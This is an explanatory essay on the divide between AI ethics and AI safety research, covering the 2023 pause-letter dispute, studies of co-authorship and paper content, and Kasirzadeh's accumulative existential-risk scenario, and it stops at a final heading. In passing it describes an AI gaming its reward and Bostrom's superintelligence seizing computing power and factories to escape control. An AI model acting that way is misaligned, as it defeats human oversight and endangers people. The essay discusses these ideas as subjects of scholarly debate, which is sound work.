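# Whether philosophers can bridge the divide between AI ethics and AI safety

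## The two fields and the distance between them

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields of research on harm from artificial intelligence. AI ethics covers fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of AI systems, mostly those already in use. AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems, and in practice it centres on control, robustness (whether a system keeps working under unfamiliar or hostile conditions) and catastrophic risk, though the scope of the term is disputed. The two fields developed largely separately. For several years their members have argued, sometimes bitterly, about which harms deserve attention and money, and some philosophers have proposed ways to join the fields.

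Researchers in AI ethics typically ask whether a system treats some people worse than others, and who is responsible when it does. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published tests of software that classifies faces by gender. It misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of white men, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023). Researchers in the field audit systems like this one, devise measures of fairness between groups, and involve the people affected in the design process. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) traces the field's roots to work on algorithmic bias, machine ethics, critical theory and the social study of science and technology. The field's main venues are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference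 on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which both began in 2018.

Philosophers helped to found AI safety. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treated machines far more capable than people as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit a 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning such worries into engineering problems. Its five problems were how to prevent a system from causing harmful side effects as it pursues a goal, prevent it from gaming its reward, supervise it when people cannot check everything, let it explore without disaster, and keep it reliable when conditions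 differ from those in training. Effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good possible with limited resources, has heavily influenced the field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, point out that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference exclusively its own. Much of the work appears as preprints, on laboratories' websites, and on forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

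Roytburg and Miller say the two fields diagnose failures differently. Safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, and ethics researchers to a social system that passes old inequities on to the machine. For example, Amazon once built a recruiting tool that learned from mostly male résumés and came to prefer men. A safety researcher would see a system that optimised the wrong target, while an ethics researcher would ask why the company took its own past hiring as the standard and what a rejected woman could have done about it. Both would be right about the tool, but they would go on to work on different problems.

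Differences of belief and value underlie the divide. Bristow and colleagues think the root difference may be over how likely an AI system is to escape human control. Many in safety expect this to become possible eventually, while many in ethics put the chance near zero for the foreseeable future. They also find that the safety agenda reflects mainly utilitarian values, which count everyone's interests, including those of future people, while the ethics agenda reflects mainly egalitarian or prioritarian values, which put the worst-off first. But they stress that the two camps are stereotypes and that many researchers fit neither. The labels "ethics" and "safety" don't clearly separate the two fields' concerns either. A duty to future generations is an ethical concern, and Porcha Woodruff, whom police arrested on a false facial recognition match when she was eight months pregnant, could fairly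 call the technology a safety problem.

### The quarrel of 2023

The disagreement reached the newspapers in March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It eventually drew more than 31,000 signatures. The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, but also "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Its first footnote, supporting the claim that such systems pose profound risks, listed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* directly below *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). In that paper, Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had warned that large language models reproduce the prejudices in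 their training text.

The four authors criticised the letter in a statement quoted at length in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. They agreed with some of the recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but dismissed the rest as "fearmongering and AI hype". They wanted attention on the companies that were exploiting workers and centralising power. Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan objected that a pause would do nothing about misinformation, leaks of personal data or the unpaid use of artists' work (Fortune, 2023).

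Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that both short-term and long-term risks should be taken seriously, and that citing someone implied only that the person supported that particular sentence. The institute added that it was not indifferent to present harms, including discrimination and the concentration of economic power.

The two sides were closer on policy than their tone suggests. The institute's letter asked for independent audits, new regulators, watermarking and legal liability for harm. The critics' *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, called for transparency, accountability and an end to exploitative labour practices. They disagreed about whether the threat was uncontrollable AI or companies under too little control, and about who gains when the public worries about uncontrollable AI. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who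 was cited in the letter, fitted neither side. She told Reuters that AI could worsen existential threats such as nuclear war without reaching human-level intelligence, an idea close to what the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh would later call accumulative risk.

A more personal exchange followed a few weeks later. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to warn that such systems might take over. Gebru had lost her job at Google in 2020, in a dispute over the *Stochastic Parrots* paper (Google maintained that she resigned). When CNN asked Hinton about that, he replied that her concerns were not "as existentially serious" as his. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, who had also left Google after organising protests there, called his reply stunning in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't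 'consciousness'*. She took it to mean that harms to Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers were not existential *to him*. A coalition letter hosted by the advocacy group Free Press likewise rejected the idea that wealthy white men get to decide what counts as an existential threat to society.

Part of this disagreement comes from confusion over the word "existential". Hinton meant a threat to the existence of humanity, while Whittaker and the coalition meant a threat to the lives and standing of particular people. Both uses make sense, and a harm can be existential in one sense but not the other. But most of the quarrel would remain even if everyone agreed on the word. When Rolling Stone India asked Hinton whether he stood by the remark, he said that replacement by a smarter intelligence was the more serious threat to humanity, "even though bias and discrimination are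 happening now and need to be confronted urgently". That ranks the two by severity, but where the next grant should go also depends on how likely each harm is and how much the money would change. Whittaker also complained that Hinton had not shown up when colleagues risked their jobs to raise concerns. He said he had never dealt with Gebru at Google and had kept quiet because colleagues he trusted disagreed about her case.

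### Three things "bridging" can mean

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish three projects that are called bridging. The first is to join communities, so that researchers share conferences, departments and funders. The second is to join worldviews, by working on the moral and political values that lead one person to worry most about extinction and another about injustice. The third is to join research problems, by finding questions that both fields need answered.

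The fields can be close in one respect and far apart in another. Hinton and Gebru had the same employer but, by his account, no contact. The Future of Life Institute and *Stochastic Parrots* both called for watermarks but agreed on little else. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh are unsure whether merging communities or worldviews would be good, since separate groups can pursue independent lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would dilute. Anyone who says the fields are far apart or getting closer therefore has to specify in which respect.

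### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller measured the distance between the two communities. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and safety between 2020 and 2025, and kept the 6,442 that concerned either field. Then they drew a network in which each author is a point and a link joins each pair of co-authors.

The results depend on how they labelled the papers. They compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords by hand from surveys of each field, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers from those that matched at least one keyword. They scored each remaining paper by dividing its safety matches by all its matches. They labelled a paper pure safety if it scored 1, pure ethics if it scored 0, and mixed if it fell in between. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609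 mixed ones. They labelled each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers together. Some of the keywords are debatable. "Explainability" counts as a safety keyword, for instance, though making automated decisions intelligible to the people they affect is an old concern of AI ethics.

In the network, 83.1% of links join two authors in the same field, whereas random mixing between two camps of about this size would give roughly half. That looks like strong separation, but the network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and 51% of them were classified as mixed. Only 27% were pure safety and 22% pure ethics.

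Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as collaboration between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which leaves out the mixed half of authors. By their own definitions, this description cannot be right. A paper counts toward the label of every co-author, so an author with only safety papers can never have a co-author with only ethics papers. Without the mixed authors, the share of links within one field would therefore be 100%.

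The other percentages give a clue. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of safety researchers' links stay in safety and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links stay in ethics. Suppose there are 100 links inside safety. Then 36 lead out of it. If all 36 go to ethics authors, there must be 77 links inside ethics, and 177 links out of 213 stay within a field. That is 83.1%, exactly the published figure, with no room left for a third group. So they apparently sorted the mixed authors into whichever camp they leaned toward. (Counting a link between two mixed authors as a link within one field could also produce 83.1%, but the figure would then mean even less.)

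On that reading, the result still shows that people who lean toward safety mostly write with others who lean the same way, and likewise in ethics, but it is not evidence of two completely separate groups. The 51% is also somewhat suspect, because a researcher with ten papers on robustness and one that mentions deepfakes counts as "mixed".

The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. The paper's abstract and that of the version Roytburg and Miller (2026) published in conference proceedings both say instead that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random over the same network, the figure for authors was still 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore comes from the fact that co-authorship networks have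 hubs, rather than from the divide between the fields.

Their measure of reach is more convincing, though the difference is modest. Within five links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, against 21.5% in a randomly labelled network. But the share for pairs of ethics researchers is only 15.0%, so at that range an ethics author is slightly more likely to be connected to someone in safety than to another ethics author.

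### How often papers address the other field

Co-authorship shows who works together but not what they write, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined the content of 3,555 papers in the later revision of a study that first appeared in March 2026. The ethics papers are all those from FAccT and AIES since 2018. The safety papers combine an earlier collection of peer-reviewed work with papers from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement and on integration. Engagement is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields, and integration is how far it brings the two fields' concerns into one framework. Scores of 3 and 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores on the two scales give four modes.

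| Mode | Engagement / integration | What Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mean by it | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low / low | Refusing to engage with the substance of the other side | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low / high | Sharing topics or venues while avoiding the hard disagreements | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
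| Critical bridging | high / high | Naming the disagreements and still building joint work on shared problems | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | high / low | Trying to discredit the other side | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

Disengagement thus accounts for 95.4% of the papers with a full text to score. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a "deliberate refusal", but their scoring includes any paper that is low on both scales. A paper on the inner circuits of a language model that never mentions fairness is in the same category as one whose author despises the subject. Most of the 95.4% probably reflects ordinary specialisation. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field.

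When ethics papers engage with safety, they are more likely to attack it than safety papers are to attack ethics. Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 come from ethics and six from safety. Some ethics papers argue that fears of losing control assume machines that work far better than those now deployed. Others make the distraction argument, that attention to existential risk takes resources away from present harms. Safety papers more often mention ethical concerns alongside their own without discussing them further. These counts don't establish that safety researchers are less combative. Papers criticizing other people's framing are normal at FAccT, and safety researchers can criticize AI ethics in forum posts, which this study does not count.

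The two fields both meet and clash over values. Normative and moral reasoning features in 30.5% of the critical bridging papers and 31.3% of the confrontational ones, against 9.9% of the disengaged ones. Many of the bridging papers take a safety technique, such as training a model on human preferences, and ask whose preferences the model should learn. Some of the confrontational papers deny that plural, contested values can be combined into one target.

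A fifth of the disengaged papers deal with robustness, or resistance to attack and failure, but none of the 59 bridging papers do. Yet the topic raises ethical questions. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier findings that methods for reducing toxic output can bias a model against marginalised groups, and that making a system both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Someone has to decide who loses out in these trade-offs, but so far almost nobody in either field has treated that decision as a joint problem.

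Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores for 272 papers themselves, including every paper that the model had first put in one of the three rare modes but only 100 of the disengaged ones. Their initial agreement with the model was modest, with a Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed and changed their own scores when they were persuaded, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. That is a sensible way to clean up data, but the higher figures no longer compare two independent judgements. There are only 59 bridging papers, so scoring a few of them differently would shift the percentages noticeably, though the broad contrast between values and robustness would probably remain.

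Sorting papers by venue is also crude. Dori-Hacohen's paper on AI as an existential risk factor counts as ethics because it appeared at AIES. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also set aside work called "sociotechnical AI safety", which studies a system together with the people and institutions around it. That work is one of the first places to look for connections between the two fields.

Above all, they studied only how to bridge research problems. They argue that bridging communities or worldviews would require anthropological and sociological fieldwork. This is plainly true for communities but less obvious for worldviews, because whether two sets of values really conflict, or only seem to, is partly a question for philosophers.

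## Widening AI safety to include present social harms

By the summer of 2023, Britain had put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce and was planning a summit on AI safety. The large AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in the field, even as they cut the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harms from current systems. In July, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, responded with an editorial in *Science*, *AI safety on whose terms?* They called the field's prevailing technical agenda inadequate and argued that only a sociotechnical approach, which also considers the people, institutions and incentives around a system, could limit the current and potential dangers of advanced AI.

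In a passage quoted in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), Lazar and Nelson also warned that people use digital technologies to gain money and power, and that democracy, justice and human rights suffer when nobody restrains them. They argued that safety work on advanced AI should therefore include "understanding and mitigating risks to those values".

So the editorial makes separate claims about method and scope, and a reader can accept either alone. Someone who worries only about extinction may still need to study how competition pushes companies to skip tests, while a reader concerned only with discrimination may look for it entirely inside a model.

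### What the approach catches

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the claim about method into a testing procedure. They borrowed from system safety, a school of safety engineering. Earlier safety engineers examined each component for ways it could fail and treated the combined results as a measure of the whole system's safety. This approach fails when people and software interact freely, because the interaction itself can cause harm.

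Weidinger and colleagues therefore test at three layers. For misinformation, a capability test measures how often a model produces false statements. A human interaction test measures whether people believe them, which depends on who is using the product and how clearly it labels synthetic content. A systemic impact test checks for effects on public trust and shared knowledge, which depend partly on whether a society has working fact-checkers. In October 2023, the team collected every relevant evaluation it knew of, and most tested only capability. Three quarters covered only text, four evaluations covered audio, and none covered video.

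Medical chatbots show what a capability test can miss. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors, and asked them to name possible conditions and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

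When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Fewer than 34.5% of people using the same models named one. The control group's odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The chatbot users also did no better than the control group at identifying the right course of action.

Bean and colleagues found that the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations they read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users received several suggestions, about a third of them correct, and often failed to pick the right one. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but a model told one to seek emergency care and the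 other to lie down in a dark room.

Exam-style questions on the same medical topics did not predict these failures. Simulated patients didn't either, which is more worrying because simulation is the obvious cheap substitute for a trial. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results correlated only weakly with the real people's results.

The participants were acting out scenarios, so nobody came to harm. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for the missing symptom, so the size of the gap may have changed. A developer could only find that out by testing with people again. The trial also didn't examine the systemic layer, such as what would happen if a health service closed a telephone advice line because a chatbot was available.

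This is good evidence for Lazar and Nelson's claim about method but weak evidence for their claim about scope, because a missed brain haemorrhage is a safety failure under any definition of safety.

### What counts as sociotechnical

Beyond testing, it is harder to say what the approach includes. In *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, Curtis, Iyer and colleagues make fifteen proposals, drawn mostly from a 2023 workshop in Berkeley. Some, such as designing liability rules, supporting whistleblowers, and running experiments on how citizens can deliberate about AI, clearly need lawyers and social scientists. Others, such as making models' behaviour easier to interpret and evaluating the reward models used in training, were already ordinary AI safety research.

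Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left "sociotechnical AI safety" out of their survey of the two fields, partly because it "remains unclear what the term denotes in practice" and how it differs from other safety work. They also suspect that calls for a sociotechnical turn help explain why safety papers more often mention ethical concerns alongside safety concerns without engaging with them. They did not trace any paper to such a call, so this is conjecture. Still, there is a real risk that a safety team could add a paragraph on "social context" and change nothing else.

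Some work joins the two fields at a deeper level. *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety*, from the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, describes a Stanford workshop that Lazar co-organised. There, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that a standard formal argument in AI safety, about systems that exploit an imperfect measure of what people want, also supports wider participation in building AI. A system that optimises hard for a measure tends to sacrifice whatever the measure omits, and designers who consult only people like themselves will omit what matters to everyone else.

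Lazar has since moved some way toward the safety researchers. In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he defends research on the harms of systems that do not exist yet and allows that future risks might be morally more serious than current ones. He still faults much existential risk theory for predicting what a superintelligence will do without looking at the world it enters. He also repeats the editorial's complaint that focusing on the worst outcomes gives no guidance for the more likely worlds in which humanity survives but society changes irreversibly.

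His use of the word "safe" seems to have shifted too. In 2023 he and Nelson included risks to democracy in what safety must address. In 2025 he warns that a superintelligence could be safe and still do decisive damage to democracy by taking over decisions that citizens ought to make. He may only be borrowing the companies' sense of the word to criticise them. Still, his warning makes sense because most readers recognise a narrower meaning of "safe", which the next proposal is meant to change.

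### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose the Safety Conception, under which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from building and using AI systems. Work on biased hiring tools and work on AI takeover both qualify.

Many safety researchers would agree with this, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini think that is part of the problem. They distinguish a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they use, from its operative concept, which actually guides them. Safety organisations often define their field by harm in general but treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal.

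They find two narrower conceptions of AI safety in use. On the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems. On the Engineering Conception, it is a branch of safety engineering, so it includes only research that uses engineering methods. Their main example of the second view is Weidinger and colleagues, who hoped that a sociotechnical approach rooted in system safety would bring ethics and safety researchers together. That reading is rather strict, since Weidinger and colleagues describe their approach as inspired by system safety, and taking inspiration from engineering doesn't require excluding moral theorists.

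Harding and Kirk-Giannini use conceptual engineering to choose between the three conceptions, which means they ask which concept of AI safety would best serve our purposes, and not just how people currently use the term. The two purposes they name are to explain why the field's central research programmes belong together and to help reduce the harms that AI systems cause.

On explanation, they start with the variety of work already accepted as AI safety research. Some safety researchers argue about whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power, while others write software to detect unusual inputs. Both kinds of work aim to prevent harm. The Catastrophic Conception fits badly because most technical safety research consists of experiments on present models and has no special tie to catastrophe. It also obscures the causes that different harms share. For example, a language model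 can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both. The Engineering Conception would exclude the theoretical work on power-seeking, which doesn't use engineering methods.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare how well three imaginary research communities would reduce harm. In the Safe Scenario, the community ranks projects by how much harm it expects them to prevent, and governments consult experts according to how much they know about preventing harm. The community in the Catastrophic Scenario considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, while the one in the Engineering Scenario considers only engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the Safe Scenario would reduce harm best because the restrictions in the other two sideline useful projects and experts.

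They also give practical reasons for widening AI safety. Technical work is easier to do and check on existing systems. Under the Catastrophic Conception, two teams could run similar experiments and only the one that talked about future systems would count as doing safety. Companies could also advertise their concern about distant catastrophes while resisting effective regulation.

They therefore argue that researchers on social and catastrophic harms should publish and present in the same venues, and found new ones if necessary. Those who study toxic output should follow work on how models function internally, and those who study deception by AI should draw on research into misinformation. They also argue that AI companies should not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that safety funders should be open to proposals that never mention catastrophe.

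Some of this has started. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a professional body, deliberately brings AI ethics and AI safety together. But as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out, groups can share a conference and still keep to separate sessions.

### Does the definition do the work?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's comparison of scenarios is weaker than it looks. They describe the Safe Scenario as a community that picks projects by expected harm reduction, then conclude that it would be good at reducing harm, which nearly follows from the description. They need to show that a community that adopted their definition of AI safety would pick projects this way, but the definition only settles which projects are eligible. A field open to every kind of harm could still choose projects because they are fashionable or easy to measure.

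The comparison also leaves out everyone who works outside the field. If AI safety covered only catastrophe, researchers on bias could carry on in AI ethics, with their own conferences and methods. A hospital's heart unit does not harm cancer patients by declining to treat them if the hospital also has a cancer unit. The narrow definition does damage only if money and influence go to whatever is called "safety" and AI ethics gets too little. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that a concept has effects through funding and policy advice, and the events behind Lazar and Nelson's editorial suggest that they were at least partly right in 2023. But this depends on how funders and governments behave, which could change.

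A community that sincerely tried to rank projects by expected harm would still disagree about which to fund. Suppose a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, someone who counts expected lives saved would value it at 8,000 lives, and at far more if future generations count. Someone who puts the chance of AI takeover at zero would see no value in a project aimed at preventing it. Someone who gives priority to the worst-off may prefer to fix a welfare algorithm that is cutting off poor families today. All three could endorse the Safety Conception and fund completely different research. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophe will not have more merit than other work, but they offer no estimate.

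They acknowledge that the definition also excludes part of AI ethics. Questions about who may legitimately hold power over others are not naturally questions about harm. Explaining a decision to the person it affects may matter in itself, even if the explanation prevents no harm. Accountability is primarily about justice for people who have already been harmed. If a bank's software correctly predicts that an applicant will default, refusing the loan may be harmless by any measure the bank uses, but the applicant may still have a right to know the reason and challenge it.

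This sets Harding and Kirk-Giannini apart from Lazar and Nelson, whose editorial put justice and democracy at the centre of safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini could remove the difference by counting every injustice as a harm, but then AI safety would cover almost anything bad that anyone does with AI. If they don't, their demand that companies stop running separate ethics and safety teams goes further than their definition supports, because a merged team whose job was to reduce harm would have no clear reason to work on the case of the applicant the bank refused.

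### The dilution objection

Other critics think the wide definition already covers too much. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans are different projects and need different names. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, wanted people to name their specific concern, such as deepfakes. Albergotti compared the wide definition to asking the US workplace safety agency to also handle discrimination, retraining and carbon emissions.

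The worry is also political. Albergotti was writing in March 2024, soon after Google's Gemini model had produced pictures of America's founding fathers as Black. A person who attended a panel of the White House's AI advisory committee that week feared that voters would associate safety with "woke AI", and that safety work on bioweapons would suffer as a result.

Nelson replied that the wide sense came first. She said academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had defined safety broadly before the British government tried to narrow it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini share her conclusion but say the catastrophic sense is as old as the phrase "AI safety". It hardly matters who is right, since the oldest usage isn't necessarily the best one now.

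Yudkowsky also guessed that AI bias researchers were widening the term "AI safety" to stop efforts to prevent extinction. That motive does not fit the philosophers who have argued most carefully for widening it. Kirk-Giannini has co-written a survey of the arguments for catastrophic risk from AI, and Lazar thinks a superintelligence is a proper subject for ethics.

Some critics of the companies feared the opposite, that the language of safety would absorb all other concerns about AI. In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. Chen (2023) observed in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* that even this speech tied policy to "safe AI".

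Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer a version of the dilution objection. They say that in the Safe Scenario, work on preventing catastrophe loses only its automatic priority. It will still come first if it prevents more harm than the alternatives, and a community that put it first when it didn't would be making the world less safe.

As a point about ideal ranking, this is right. It does not address the political worry about how bioweapons research would be affected by sharing a name with a quarrel over image generators. It also assumes that reviewers can fairly judge the merit of very different projects. A bias audit produces results about identifiable people within months, whereas nobody can point to a catastrophe that a successful project prevented. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves stress that work on existing systems is easier to assess. Reviewers ranking everything on one list would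 be tempted to favour such work for that reason, even when other projects addressed greater expected harm.

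## Kasirzadeh's argument that smaller harms can add up to existential catastrophe

Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception counts both biased hiring tools and human extinction as harms, but it leaves open whether social harms can contribute to extinction. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that social harms can help cause an existential catastrophe. Manipulation, surveillance or mass unemployment alone would not end civilisation, but together they could weaken it so badly that it collapses and never recovers. If she is right, even a researcher who cares only about human survival has a reason to study these harms.

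Kasirzadeh, in a 2025 paper in *Philosophical Studies*, contrasts her view with the usual one, which she calls the decisive hypothesis. It holds that existential risk from superintelligence is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that kill everyone or cause an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". On her own accumulative hypothesis, AI causes a series of smaller disruptions that gradually wear down society's resilience, until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

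Ord and Kasirzadeh may disagree less than this suggests. Ord's remark is about the catastrophe itself, not how long its causes took to build up. According to a review of his 2020 book *The Precipice* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he counts an unrecoverable collapse as an existential catastrophe, along with extinction and permanent dystopia. A collapse after decades of decay would still have a moment when recovery became impossible. Kasirzadeh also notes that Ord describes climate change as a gradual process, and she adds a gradual route to existential catastrophe from AI.

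Dori-Hacohen and Benjamin Bucknall had already argued in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that AI can worsen other existential threats. Kasirzadeh goes further and argues that the social harms can combine into a catastrophe of their own.

### How the two routes differ

Kasirzadeh compares the routes using systems analysis, which studies how a disturbance in one part of a connected system spreads and grows. Her example of the decisive route is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligence told to make as many paperclips as possible. It seizes computing power, then factories and energy, and each gain makes it better at getting the next and harder to stop. The disturbance has one source, reaches every part of society the machine needs, and accelerates in one direction, unchecked.

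On the accumulative route, many different AI systems each cause harm where people use them, and these harms spread through particular links between the economy, politics and the military. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. The damage builds slowly until society reaches a threshold where a small push has a huge effect, like glass that shatters under rising pressure.

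### The MISTER scenario

Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a thought experiment set in 2040, called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By then, deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people struggle to tell real documents from fakes. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids, while private laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, so people censor themselves. Privacy breaches and discriminatory profiling are routine. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and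 Chinese-centred blocs.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Small faults in the AI systems that run healthcare and communications turn into large ones. Governments are too busy at home to organise a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that recovery would be extremely hard and that irreversible collapse would be a real possibility.

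The five harms contribute very unequally to this ending. Insecurity leads to the attack, economic instability leads to the crash, and manipulation and distrust prevent cooperation. The engineered pathogens play no part. Kasirzadeh lists rights infringements among the converging causes, but no step of the collapse depends on them. Without discriminatory profiling, the collapse would apparently have been just as severe. People whom the police have profiled for years may be slower to obey an emergency order, which could add a step, but someone would have to show that the effect was large. The lack of a clear role for discrimination matters because the argument is supposed to join the two fields, and discrimination is one of the central subjects of AI ethics.

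### Whether the damage accumulates

A calculation with invented numbers, not Kasirzadeh's, illustrates the argument. Suppose a society's capacity to absorb shocks starts at 100, and each of five disruptions removes 12% of what is left. Capacity falls to 88, then to about 77, 68, 60 and finally 53. The society could have survived a shock of 60 at the start but can't after the five disruptions, even though none of them looked serious on its own.

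This assumes that the society repairs nothing between disruptions. If it recovers fully each time, capacity never drops below 88 and nothing accumulates. If it regains half of its missing capacity before each new disruption, it never falls below 78, however many disruptions arrive. With these numbers, regaining just over a fifth each time is enough to stay above 60 indefinitely. The accumulative hypothesis therefore requires that harms arrive much faster than societies can repair the damage, or that they damage the ability to repair.

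Kasirzadeh believes that society becomes less able to correct itself as smaller harms accumulate, even if there are local recoveries along the way. She doesn't estimate how quickly this happens.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticises gradual scenarios on this point, complaining that Kasirzadeh's feedback loops only ever make matters worse. Even resistance backfires in her account, where citizens who resist surveillance get more of it and the protests after the blackout add to the chaos. Jedlička points out that disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised opposition, from the Luddites who broke machines in 1811–1812 to the Hollywood writers who bargained for rules on AI in 2023. Such opposition could slow or redirect AI before the damage builds up. It could also turn into violent conflict, and Jedlička warns against assuming that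 humanity will escape this time because it has escaped before.

Some evidence from the distant past suggests that shocks don't simply add up. In *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations*, Riris, Silva and colleagues (2024) used radiocarbon dates to study 154 population downturns in 16 regions over 30,000 years. Populations with more frequent downturns tended to lose less in each one and to recover better. If the same pattern held in the calculation above, the 12% loss would shrink as shocks recurred.

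This evidence is only suggestive. A region can have many recorded downturns only if its population grows again between them, so the method of counting may explain part of the link between frequent downturns and recovery. Recovery was also slow and often partial. The median downturn lasted 98 years, and 86% of downturns ended with the population still below its starting level. And drought does not impair people's ability to agree on what is happening, as disinformation might. Still, the study is a reason not to assume that smaller harms accumulate.

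Kasirzadeh's reply to another objection is also weak on recovery. The objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. She answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, and cites COVID-19, which grew from a regional health crisis into a global emergency that disrupted economies and supply chains. The pandemic shows that trouble can spread fast, but not that the damage is permanent, and economies and supply chains largely recovered within a few years.

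A better reply would be that earlier collapses were local. Surviving neighbours could trade with the ruined region or resettle it, whereas a global collapse would leave no neighbours. Even so, Kasirzadeh would need to explain why the survivors could not rebuild over the following thousand years. It is also unclear how long a collapse has to last to count as existential. The philosopher Hilary Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that researchers have not fully agreed on what makes an event an existential catastrophe.

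### The size of the trigger and the missing probability

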